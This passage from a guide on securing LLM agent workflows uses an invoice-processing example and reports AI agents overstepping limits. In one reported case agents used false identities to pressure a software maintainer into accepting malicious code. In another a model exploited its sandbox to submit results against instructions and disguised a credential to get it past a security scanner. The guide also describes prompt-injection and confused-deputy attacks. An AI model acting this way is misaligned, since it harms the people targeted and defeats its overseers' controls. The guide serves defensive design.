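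Coarse scales also make scenarios hard to rank. Eight of OpenClaw's nine scenarios have High impact, so their scores can only be 3, 6 or 9. And because each scenario takes the highest impact given to any threat source, an accident can get the same impact grade as an attack. Based on the owner's answers, accidental corruption of the database has Moderate impact and deliberate corruption has High impact. The mistaken cancellation of paid bookings is an accident, but it is graded High and scores 6, whereas a Moderate grade would have given it 4.

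Taking the highest likelihood among the routes ignores how many routes there are. If an attacker has five independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, but the maximum is still 10 per cent. Routes into the same model are unlikely to be independent, since a model that ignores hidden instructions in an email will probably ignore many of them on a web page too. Depending on how the routes are related, the combined chance can range from 10 per cent, if all five always succeed or fail together, to 50 per cent, if no two ever succeed together, so the maximum is the most optimistic estimate possible.

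Taking the lowest likelihood across objectives tends to err in the opposite direction, overstating the risk. Suppose an injection succeeds half the time, and the data gets out in half of those cases. The attacker then succeeds 25 per cent of the time, but the minimum is 50 per cent. The minimum is right only if the less likely objective never succeeds without the other. The two rules' errors may partly cancel out, but an analyst can't tell from the final score whether they have.

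Van hamme and colleagues concede that their rules may underestimate the risk when several moderately likely routes interact. To address this, they report both the risk from the easiest path and the full attack surface, meaning all the feasible routes. When the developer turned on the OpenClaw sandbox, the score stayed at 9, which on its own makes the sandbox look worthless. A list of open routes would show that the sandbox had closed the one through curl. The list also shows how much work remains, because a scenario with one open route is easier to fix than one with eight, even if both score 6.

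The second view only partly solves the problem, and the authors leave a formal way of combining likelihoods to future work. They also point out that a tree can contain only attacks that the analyst knows about or the catalogues list. Their evidence for the method is a worked example on a single agent, and they did not check the scores against real incidents. They suggest that attack tests and operational logs could improve the likelihood ratings.

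### Expert votes and incident records

OWASP tried something similar for a whole industry in its 2026 list for LLM applications, which combined expert votes with incident records for the first time. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, told the security company ReversingLabs that the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for classifiers to sort them by type of risk.

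The votes made up 75 per cent of the ranking and the incidents 25 per cent. In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads explain that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn the judgement of people who do the work. The incident data could still move a risk up or down a tier if it differed sharply from the votes.

Excessive agency rose to third place because practitioners considered it a growing danger and the incident records also showed damage from agents that could act on their own. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagreed with the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security faults, so restricting it could make the system less secure. But an agent can have the access it needs to repair faults without also having, say, the right to pay suppliers.

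Practitioners' votes and the incident records differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the votes and near the top in the incidents. Invicti suggests that many teams still picture a person reading a chatbot's answer, when the output may now go straight into a tool call or another program. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh overall, a position that largely reflects the weight OWASP gave to the votes. A firm whose workflow acts on a model's output without a human check has good reason to rank the risk higher.

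Prompt injection, by contrast, came first in the practitioner vote, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach a public database.

That is plausible, but the incident counts can't confirm it. The numbers would also be low if attackers seldom tried, if victims didn't notice, or if companies kept successful attacks to themselves. Some injections may also be recorded as something else, such as the data leak they caused. Invicti goes too far in claiming that the low counts mean the defences are working, because a database of reported incidents doesn't show how many attacks took place.

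Reporting bias affects accidental errors too. If the invoice firm overpays a supplier because a model misread an amount, someone will probably correct the record and tell nobody outside the company. Vulnerability databases mainly record product flaws, so a single misread invoice doesn't obviously belong in one. Publicly visible errors, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information, are more likely to end up in a database of AI harms. The counts for misinformation and prompt injection are therefore probably biased in different ways, and comparing them won't reliably show which is more common.

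An industry ranking also can't replace ratings for a particular workflow. A model that summarises documents and has no tools poses little risk of excessive agency, even though that risk is third on the list. The invoice firm can use the list to check that it hasn't missed a threat, but it needs its own evidence of how likely each threat is. For injection, it is safer to assume that hidden instructions will sometimes work and to rate what an attacker could then do. For misread amounts, the firm can count the errors in a sample of invoices and add up what they would have cost.

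## Catching wrong but plausible outputs

Suppose the invoice firm checks a sample and finds that its extraction model gets something wrong on 2 per cent of invoices. At 10,000 invoices a month, that makes 200 wrong records, which at a glance look like the other 9,800. The firm can put several kinds of check between extraction and payment. The number of errors that still reach the bank depends on what each check catches and on whether the checks tend to miss the same errors.

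### How a fluent error arises

A language model writes likely text, so it usually copies a clearly stated total correctly. If the total is missing or smudged, the model may write a typical-looking amount, particularly when the output format requires one. Making the field optional makes invented amounts less likely, but the model may then leave it blank even when the value is on the page. The next step receives the same blank field whether the model missed the value or the supplier never gave one.

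A model can also put a real value in the wrong place, such as the subtotal in the total field, or add a detail that the source doesn't support. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives an example with a one-sentence invoice for $1,530.00, dated 12 February 2024. The output has the right supplier and currency, but the total is 1530.50 and the date is 31 February.

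Errors like these are common even when the format is nearly always right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a document, a question and a required format, then compared every value with a verified answer. The best model's values were exactly right 83.0 per cent of the time on Wikipedia passages, 67.2 per cent on text versions of PDFs and 23.7 per cent on meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which had the highest overall score, produced a valid format 99.3 per cent of the time but a completely correct answer 46.9 per cent of the time.

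Those numbers probably overstate the problem for a typical business. The scoring counts "United States" as wrong where the answer is "American", and the test ran most models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. The benchmark also comes from a company whose own model is among the 21. But these factors don't easily explain such a large gap between valid and correct outputs. *LLMStructBench* (2026), another benchmark, also scores validity and correctness separately, and Singh and colleagues report that it still found wrong values in correctly structured output.

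The next step accepts a wrong value because it usually checks only what it needs to run. Payment code needs a number in the amount field, so it accepts 12,500 even when the correct amount is 1,250. If the next step is a model, it may receive the extracted record without the original invoice and have nothing to check the amount against. People also accept errors in a well-written report if they assume the writer checked the facts.

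The checks below start with those whose results are the most certain, but the most certain check catches very few errors.

### Schema and type checks

A schema lists the fields an output must contain and each field's type, such as number or date. Some systems enforce the schema as the model writes by blocking any token that would break it. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) describes an invoice reader that does this and so guarantees that every value has the declared type.

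Schema checks catch missing fields, words where a number belongs, and output that breaks off halfway, but they can't catch a wrong number. Singh and colleagues also cite earlier research in which forcing a model into a format made the content worse, so a team that tightens the format should measure the values again.

When an output breaks the schema, the failure is obvious because the software rejects it. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson and Pennington, 2026) tested extraction from 35 PDFs and found that no model produced valid output for a financial reporting schema with 369 fields. A 99 per cent pass rate on schema checks is more likely to mislead a team, because they can mistake it for accuracy.

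### Totals, ranges and cross-field rules

A deterministic check is a test in ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same input. For an invoice, the code can add up the lines and compare the sum with the total, recalculate the tax, and look for an earlier invoice with the same number. It can also reject dates that don't exist, such as 31 February. It would also reject the total of 1530.50 if the invoice had separate lines to add up, but Goh and Mueller's example has only one amount.

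These rules miss errors that are consistent with each other. If there is only one line and the model misplaces the decimal point in both that line and the total, the two still match. The firm's limit of 5,000 euros would catch 1,250 written as 12,500, but not 125 written as 1,250.

Similar rules can help with text. The consulting firm EY withdrew a report on loyalty schemes. According to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*, the report's summary gave 200 billion US dollars as the value of the whole market in loyalty points, and a later page gave the same figure as the value of unredeemed points alone. A program that grouped sentences by the figures they contain would have put the two claims next to each other, though someone would still have had to read them.

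A rule that is too strict raises many false alarms, for instance when a supplier rounds the tax on each line, but nothing signals that a rule is too loose. The firm should therefore count how often each rule rejects something. A sudden rise may mean that a supplier has changed its layout. If a rule hasn't rejected anything for a year, somebody should check that it is still running.

### Reconciliation with an independent record

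The firm can also compare the invoice with an independent record, the purchase order. Its purchasing staff create the order, so a model's misreading of the invoice doesn't affect it. This comparison can catch a wrong amount that passes every internal rule. It can't catch errors in fields that the order doesn't contain, such as the invoice date, and it doesn't help when there is no order.

The comparison also has to be able to expose an error. In the invoice workflow, the matching agent searches for an order that seems to fit, so a wrong amount may lead it to the wrong order, which then appears to confirm the amount. It would be safer for ordinary code to look up only the order number printed on the invoice and send everything else to a person. The supplier notes wouldn't work as the independent record, because they come from emails that anyone can send.

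If reconciliation misses an error, the firm may not find out until an order is still open months after delivery or a supplier complains about an underpayment, and suppliers are less likely to report overpayments.

West Midlands Police could have avoided a public embarrassment with a check of this kind. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham was considering whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa. The force's written report of 24 October stated that Maccabi's last match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. An interviewee told the police inspectorate that the claim came from a Microsoft Copilot search, according to *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). The chief constable had told the inspectors that the force didn't use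 AI to prepare the report.

The group had already decided on 16 October not to admit the fans, so the report didn't cause that decision. But the group's chair wanted to rely on the report when reconsidering it. Checking a list of past fixtures would have exposed the invented match in a minute or two.

The report also claimed that Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam, but the force's own records of a Dutch briefing put the number at about 2,000. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that the 5,000 figure referred to an Israeli national team match in Paris. Cooke doesn't attribute this mistake to Copilot, and a person could easily have made it. Comparing the report with the force's records would have revealed the discrepancy whatever its cause.

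The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that senior officers repeated Copilot's inaccurate claims to the advisory group and to Parliament, and that the force failed to do "even basic due diligence". The force had a dedicated intelligence structure, but Cooke found that some of the report's material never passed through it. A workflow can have the same fault if a check covers only the usual route and an urgent document takes another.

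### Citations checked against the source text

When a model cites sources for its claims, each citation needs checking. Ordinary code can look up the source in a catalogue to check that it exists, and search its text for any quoted words. A person or another model has to judge whether the source supports the claim.

Two automatic checks could have caught errors in a government report by Deloitte Australia. Newsday (2025) reports that the firm agreed to refund part of the 440,000 Australian dollars it received for the report, which contained apparent AI errors. These included references to academic papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). A catalogue search would have flagged the papers, and a text search of the judgment would have flagged the quotation. Instead, Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, found the errors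 after the report had appeared on a government website.

A reviewer has to open the cited source itself, not just search the web for the reference. The EY report cited a McKinsey study that doesn't exist, and the same false citation had appeared word for word in an obscure blog post six months earlier. A quick search could have found the post and seemed to confirm the study.

A source can also be real and still not support the claim. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* describes a KPMG report with 45 citations. GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, found that only five correctly pointed to the cited source. The report claimed that the airline Emirates had a chatbot called Sara that could change passengers' flights. Sara is actually a robot assistant that can't change bookings. GPTZero has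 a commercial interest in such findings, but several organisations named in the report also told the Financial Times that the report's claims about them were untrue or misleading.

Accenture has been accused of publishing research with as many as 15 invented citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*). In biomedical research, about 57 in every 10,000 papers now contain fabricated references, 12 times the rate in 2023, according to a Lancet study cited in Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*.

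The invoice firm can adapt the quotation check. The extraction model would return the exact line it took each value from, and ordinary code would confirm that the line appears in the invoice and contains the value. This would catch the total of 1530.50, because that number isn't on the page. It wouldn't catch a subtotal entered as the total, because that line is real, and it can't detect a line the model skipped. If the software that turns scans into text garbles a line, the check may reject a correct value.

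### Recomputing by another method

The firm can sometimes get the same value in another way. For example, code can calculate a due date from the invoice date and the payment terms, then compare it with the date the model extracted. For its largest suppliers, the firm could write small programs that read the total from a fixed place on the page.

Checking an output with a second method catches mistakes that only the first method makes. It can't catch errors in an input that both methods share, such as a smudged digit or a fraudulent invoice. Running the same model again is a weaker check. It may reveal a random error, but a model that always confuses two fields on a supplier's form will probably confuse them again.

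Disagreement between the two methods is easy to see but doesn't show which one is wrong, so a person has to check the invoice. If both give the same wrong answer, the record passes.

### A second model as judge

A model judge is a language model that reads another model's input and output and decides whether the output is correct. It can catch errors that no rule covers, such as a subtotal in the wrong field. However, when it approves a wrong record, the mistake is hard to see because the approval looks the same as any other.

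Goh and Mueller report that a judge asked for one verdict on a whole record tends to overlook errors in certain fields. Asking it to score every field in a single call catches some of those errors, and making a separate call for each field works better still. But one company told them that it hit usage limits when it tried separate calls on financial documents with more than 50 fields.

The judge's verdict also has to reach something that can stop the workflow. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) used generated conversations and a thorough human review to examine a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, the automated gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 confirmed defects.

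The judge had flagged many of these problems. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But its scoring form had only three categories, so nearly all of those notes ended up under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the scores and reacted only when the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. The judge itself was weak at catching wrong prices and totals, because it didn't compare the quoted price with the data in the cart. The samples are small and the authors work for the company that built the agent, but another company could easily make the same mistake of not connecting the judge's findings to the gate.

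Judges can do much better. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model judge with human raters on answers to questions about statutes. The judge wrongly accepted 0.9 per cent of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8 per cent. The raters considered 28 per cent of the answers wrong, so the judge caught about 97 per cent of the wrong answers but also rejected 15 per cent of the correct ones. At those rates, the invoice firm's judge would catch 194 of the 200 errors each month and send 1,470 correct invoices back for checking.

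The firm therefore needs to know both the catch rate (the share of real errors that a check stops) and the rate of false alarms. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here, because a judge that approved every invoice would be right 98 per cent of the time while catching no errors.

### Errors that models share

Suppose reconciliation catches 70 per cent of the firm's 200 errors, leaving 60, and a second model checking the same invoices catches 60 per cent of the 200, or 120. If the two checks miss errors independently, the second model catches 60 per cent of the 60 that reconciliation missed, and 24 remain. If the second model catches only errors that reconciliation also catches, all 60 remain. It could also catch all 60, leaving none. The firm can't tell from the separate catch rates which of these situations it is in.

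When both checks are language models, they are likely to miss many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or of similar size shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

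Kim and colleagues also show that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. In the invoice workflow, a judge that misreads a supplier's layout in the same way as the extraction model would approve the wrong total.

More recent models also tend to make the same errors as one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Yet the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

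Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. Ten judges, made by running five smaller models with two prompt styles each, had an average correlation of 0.206, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4. The effective number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. However, the majority vote of the three leading models was also only slightly more accurate than the models' average, at 93.3 per cent against 92 per cent.

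In the invoice checks, reconciliation misses 0.3 of the errors and the second model misses 0.4. If their misses have correlation r, the share of errors that both miss is 0.3 × 0.4 + r × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6).

| How the misses are related | Errors left each month |
|---|---|
| Second model catches everything reconciliation missed | 0 |
| Independent | 24 |
| Correlation of 0.2, about the average for the ten judges made from smaller models | 33 |
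| Correlation of 0.56, the average for the three leading judges | 49 |
| Second model catches only what reconciliation caught | 60 |

The two middle correlations come from a different task, so they only give an idea of the scale. A comparison with purchase orders should share fewer blind spots with a model than a second model would, because it uses information that isn't on the invoice. Some blind spots could still overlap, since an invoice without an order number might be hard for both.

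Models make the same errors on other tasks too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote missed some of those answers because the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

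Buying the second model from another company won't necessarily help. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between models from the same one. Pairing a leading model with a much smaller one reduced it to 0.07, but the smaller models made far more mistakes. A mixed panel of 11 judges did slightly worse than the three leading models alone on one dataset (91.5 per cent against 93.3) and better on another. For the invoice firm, a better order lookup would probably help more than a third model.

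### Abstention and the exception queue

A model can also abstain by reporting that it can't find a value instead of supplying one. The workflow then sends the invoice to an exception queue for a person to handle. The output format needs an entry for abstentions, such as "not found", that differs from a blank. Abstention helps with missing and illegible values, where the model has some signal that its answer would be a guess, but it doesn't catch mistakes that come with no such signal.

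To make the decision, Goh and Mueller's method, CONSTRUCT, sends five differently worded requests to a checking model and combines the answers into a score between 0 and 1 for each field and for the whole document. Part of the document score is the harmonic mean of the field scores, which stays low if any field is doubtful. In the example invoice, the four fields score 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98. Their ordinary average is 0.54, but their harmonic mean is about 0.10. The harmonic mean suits a payment because one wrong field can make the whole record unsafe to use.

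Goh and Mueller, who work for Cleanlab, the company that developed the method, write that it lets teams handle 1 to 5 per cent of cases by hand and automate the rest reliably. For the invoice firm, that would mean a queue of 100 to 500 invoices a month. Even with perfect scores, a queue of 100 would miss at least 100 of the 200 wrong invoices. A queue of 500 would have room for all 200, but it would include nearly all of them only if their scores were among the lowest. If the scores were no better than chance, it would include about 10.

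An overlong review queue is easy to notice, although tired reviewers make mistakes too. Confident errors are harder to deal with because they never enter the queue, and asking more models may not find them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 errors that one automated judge made with high confidence. The median verdict of three language models repeated the wrong answer in 73 of those cases.

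To learn how often these errors get past both checks, the firm could plant a few hundred known errors in test invoices and count how many get through. Checking a random sample of the invoices that passed would be slower. If only 24 errors remain among nearly 10,000 invoices, a monthly sample of 100 would contain one about every four months.

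## Limiting what automated steps can do

Checks on outputs always miss some errors, and the harm they cause depends on what the workflow can do next. A misread amount may waste someone's morning if it appears in an internal report, but it costs money in a payment system.

OWASP traces excessive agency to three root causes:

- Excessive functionality means that a step has tools its task doesn't require.
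- Excessive permissions means that the accounts behind those tools can do more than the task requires.
- Excessive autonomy means that a step can take consequential actions without any outside check.

The 2026 edition keeps this division, according to SC Media and the internet services company Akamai. The invoice firm's matching agent has all three problems. It has a tool for editing supplier records, the finance account lets it change bank details, and nothing outside the model reviews a change before it takes effect. Removing the tool might not be enough if the agent can also run general commands, because it could use them to make the same edit through the same account.

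### Honest mistakes

Van hamme and colleagues give the mistaken cancellation of paid bookings a risk of 6 because two things have to go wrong. The model has to write a faulty command, which they rate as moderately likely, and the database has to carry it out, which is highly likely because the agent can change anything in it.

A read-only database role makes the second event unlikely and lowers the risk to 3, even though the model is still just as likely to write the faulty command. A sandbox wouldn't help, since the agent needs access to the database to do its job.

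But a read-only role also stops the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings, which the developer wanted it to do. The developer could instead write a small function in ordinary code that cancels unpaid bookings older than a given number of days. The agent supplies only the number, so it can't leave out the condition about payment. It could still enter 9 instead of 90, and the developer has to write and maintain a function for each kind of change.

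The lower score also depends on where the developer keeps the old password. In the example, a file in the agent's workspace contains credentials for the live database. If those credentials still give full access, the agent can use them to get around its new read-only role. An agent making an honest mistake probably wouldn't look for the file, but one searching for a way past an obstacle might.

A read-only role also doesn't prevent harm from commands that only read data. In another of the paper's scenarios, a competitor plants an instruction on a web page that leads the agent to run a query pairing every booking with every other booking. With 100,000 bookings, that is 10 billion pairs, enough to stall the platform. Time limits, a cap on connections and a check that rejects expensive queries reduce the risk score from 9 to 3. However, a legitimate annual report may also exceed the time limit.

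### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted component that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with this weakness. An attacker who controls only a minor tool can send the agent carefully worded requests that get it to misuse its access.

An attacker may be able to misuse a workflow's access without compromising a tool. In September 2026, Noma Labs, part of Noma Security, described an attack it calls workflow identity hijacking. IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?* gives the example of an outsider who writes to a company's public support address and asks for information from the finance director's latest email. If the workflow behind that address has access to the director's mail, it may send the answer. Noma says it found such a weakness in Google Workflows and that Google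 has confirmed a fix. Google acknowledges that automated flows authorised to act for a user can become key targets for attackers.

Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma Labs, distinguishes workflow identity hijacking from prompt injection. An injection changes how the model follows instructions, whereas hijacking exploits the authority the workflow uses to carry out a valid request. The email contains no hidden text or trick, so there is nothing for a manipulation filter to detect.

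Siu, He and colleagues (2026) support this distinction in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. They argue that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who asked for it and why. Deleting a file, for example, might be routine when its owner asks for it but sabotage when a stranger does. In their definition of indirect prompt injection, the instruction comes from an unauthorised source and the action doesn't serve the user's task. The support workflow's reply arguably does serve its task of answering emails, but it is still a violation because it gives private information to someone with no right to it.

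Levi recommends an explicit authorisation check between the model's output and any sensitive action. Levi's other recommendation, to check the sender's domain and drop requests from outside the organisation, applies less widely. It could work for an internal assistant, but the invoice mailbox exists to receive mail from outsiders. Ordinary code should also authenticate the domain, because a sender can forge an address. Even an authenticated internal address doesn't prove that the sender may read the finance director's mail.

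Such checks can take a long time to build. *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* (Alger, 2026) quotes Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust, who estimates that the engineering fixes take "quarters to land". He suggests starting with an audit, which he says takes a week. For every AI workflow, the team identifies the least trusted person who can supply content to it and assumes that person is hostile. Smith's company sells access-control products, but the audit doesn't require one.

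The invoice firm can do most of this from its inventory, which shows that anyone who knows the mailbox address can write to the email step. A supplier could ask what a competitor charges, and the step would have the access to answer.

### Overreach without an attacker

Agents sometimes exceed their authority without anyone trying to make them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found this in July 2026 while testing how well models could solve cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

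Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't measure how often an office workflow would overreach. The task called for hacking, and AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a configuration that isn't commercially available. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

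In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents overstepped in other runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI is still investigating whether the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

The internet access is more relevant to ordinary workflows. AISI provided it so that agents could download tools, but the agents used it to contact strangers. A company makes a similar mistake when it gives a step that needs one website access to the whole web. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

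OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes overreach during internal use of a model that can work alone for long periods. OpenAI told the model to post its results from a public programming benchmark only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's own instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox blocked the submission, and earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox so that it could submit.

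In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner and gave that reason in its comments. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to retain instructions better on long runs, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. OpenAI then restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the weeks since. However, OpenAI is assessing its own product and doesn't report how often the failures occurred.

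An agent that spends a few seconds matching an invoice has much less opportunity to look for a way around a barrier. Still, AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, so the firm should take the simple precaution of giving the agent an acceptable way to fail. If "no matching order found" counts as a proper result and sends the invoice to a person, the agent has less reason to force a match.

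### Why a prompt is not a permission system

OpenAI's model had a clear instruction to use only Slack. But an instruction in a prompt is just more text for the model to process, so it can make a forbidden action less likely but not impossible. If the matching agent violated the instruction "never change bank details" once in every 5,000 invoices, the firm would have two unauthorised changes a month.

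A permission check runs outside the model. When the agent calls a tool, ordinary code looks up what the agent's account may do, and nothing the model writes can change the result. The check can also use information that the model can't verify from text, such as who sent a request. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust points out in Alger's article that a model can't distinguish a finance chief from an anonymous attacker if both type the same sentence.

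Technical barriers fail too, as OpenAI's sandbox did, but engineers can repair a hole in a sandbox and test the repair, whereas a better prompt only changes the probability of failure. Withholding access altogether is safer still, because an agent with no route to the payment system can't misuse it.

Instructions are still useful. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and a clear prohibition might have prevented some of the attempts. Instructions can also cover rules that are too vague for a permission system to enforce, such as being polite to suppliers.

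### Separate accounts and checks on each call

The invoice firm can start by giving each step its own account, with only the permissions in the mandate:

| Step | New permissions | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Reads the mailbox and adds invoice records | None, as this step already had its own account |
| Matching | Reads invoices, orders and supplier notes, and writes only match results | Staff have to correct supplier records themselves |
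| Email | Reads mismatches, replies and notes, and sends only to addresses on file | Suppliers with new addresses wait until staff add them |
| Payment | Reads match results and bank details, and schedules payments | One more set of credentials to manage |
| Notes | Reads emails and match results, and adds new versions of notes without deleting old ones | More storage, and somebody has to clear out old versions |

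The email step's allow list of addresses is only as reliable as the process for adding to it. If the extraction step automatically saved every address it found on an invoice, an attacker could get an address onto the list by sending an invoice. The agencies also recommend allow lists for tools, specifying versions that someone regularly verifies.

Even with separate accounts, the payment code relies on the matching agent's results, so it could become a confused deputy. To prevent this, it should independently check that the order exists, the payee is the supplier named on the order, the amount matches and the firm hasn't already paid.

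Permissions can also change while a workflow is running. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to a support-ticket agent and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on its stored approvals. The attacker gains access to account-management functions, then to the billing and refund agents.

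Checking permissions at each call limits this problem because the software applies the current rules every time. The agencies also recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions, issued only when needed. If the invoice workflow makes 20 calls for each invoice and each check takes 20 milliseconds, the checks add 0.4 seconds per invoice. The greater drawback is that the firm now depends on a central permission service. If that service fails, the workflow should stop, and suppliers may have to wait for payment.

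### Carrying the requester's authority

Checking the step's account can't prevent workflow identity hijacking, because the account does have permission. The system also has to check the requester's rights. Haber suggests short-lived delegation tokens, which are digital credentials that travel with the request and are tied to the person who made it.

When a request arrives, ordinary code authenticates the sender and issues a token stating what that person may access. Each step passes the token along, and a tool runs only if both the step and the requester have permission. Even if the email step can read records about all suppliers, when it answers supplier A it gets only the records that supplier A may see, so a question about a competitor's prices returns nothing.

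Siu and colleagues represent such rules as a graph, with links from users and other sources to the resources they may access. For example, one user has a link to their own calendar but none to a colleague's. Their framework also requires knowing which input led the agent to act. They acknowledge that this isn't directly available, so developers have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

This control is harder to add than separate accounts. Older software may accept only a single service account, so the firm would need to put another program in front of it to enforce each requester's rights. The nightly notes job is also difficult because it combines emails from many suppliers and has no single requester. The firm could store and process each supplier's notes separately, but this would take more model calls.

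The logs should record the requester too. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, whom Alger also quotes, recommends recording who made each request, which identity carried it out, what data it accessed and why the system allowed it. If the log shows only that the finance account read a record, investigators can't tell whether the person behind the request had the right to see it.

### A daily cap on payments to new suppliers

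Permissions determine which actions a step can take, but the invoice firm also needs to limit how much the step can spend. The mandate allows up to 5,000 euros per invoice, with no limit on the total. The agencies recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks, and a daily spending cap works similarly.

Suppose the firm pays 10,000 invoices a month, averaging 1,200 euros each, over 20 working days, or 600,000 euros a day. A daily cap on all payments would have to allow for busy days, so the firm might set it at 900,000 euros. On an average day, fraudulent payments could still reach 300,000 euros before the cap stopped them.

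A cap on payments to new suppliers can be much lower. If the firm receives 60 invoices a month from new suppliers, averaging 1,500 euros each, they total 90,000 euros a month, or 4,500 per working day.

Now suppose a fraudster gets onto the supplier list and sends 40 invoices a day for just under 5,000 euros each. They resemble genuine orders closely enough for the workflow to approve them. Once a week, after five payment days, staff reconcile the payments with delivery records and discover the fraud. Until then, the most the firm can lose to new suppliers is the daily cap multiplied by the number of payment days:

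| Daily cap for all new suppliers | Loss before weekly reconciliation | Effect on genuine new suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1,000,000 euros | None |
| 20,000 euros | Up to 100,000 euros | Few delays |
| 10,000 euros | Up to 50,000 euros | Delays on busy days |
| 4,000 euros | Up to 20,000 euros | A growing backlog, because an average day brings 4,500 euros of genuine invoices |

A cap of 10,000 euros seems reasonable for this firm. Reconciling twice a week could roughly halve the possible loss without delaying more suppliers, but it would mean more work for staff. If they missed the fraud at the first reconciliation, the firm could lose another 50,000 euros before the next one.

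The payment code should enforce the cap itself, using one running total for all new suppliers. If each supplier had a separate cap, a fraudster could register ten companies and get ten times as much. An existing supplier should count as new again if its bank details change, or a fraudster could avoid the cap by taking over an old supplier's record.

The cap doesn't protect against established suppliers who overcharge, and a patient fraudster could get around it by delivering a few cheap orders first. Fake invoices could also use up the daily allowance and delay payments to genuine suppliers. In that case the firm avoids a possible large loss but has to sort out the delayed payments afterwards.

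### Dry runs, delays and reversals

A dry run shows what an action would do without carrying it out. Before the booking agent changes any records, ordinary code could count how many its command would affect. If the agent is meant to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days and the platform has 40 of them, a command that would cancel 3,000 is wrong. But a command that would cancel the wrong 40 bookings would pass this check.

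Van hamme and colleagues suggest using a database transaction to run commands that change data, so that the developer can inspect the result before making it permanent. But an open transaction can lock the affected records, so customers might be unable to change their bookings while the developer is away. It may be better to save a preview, cancel the transaction and run the command again after approval. The code should then count the affected records again, because the data may have changed.

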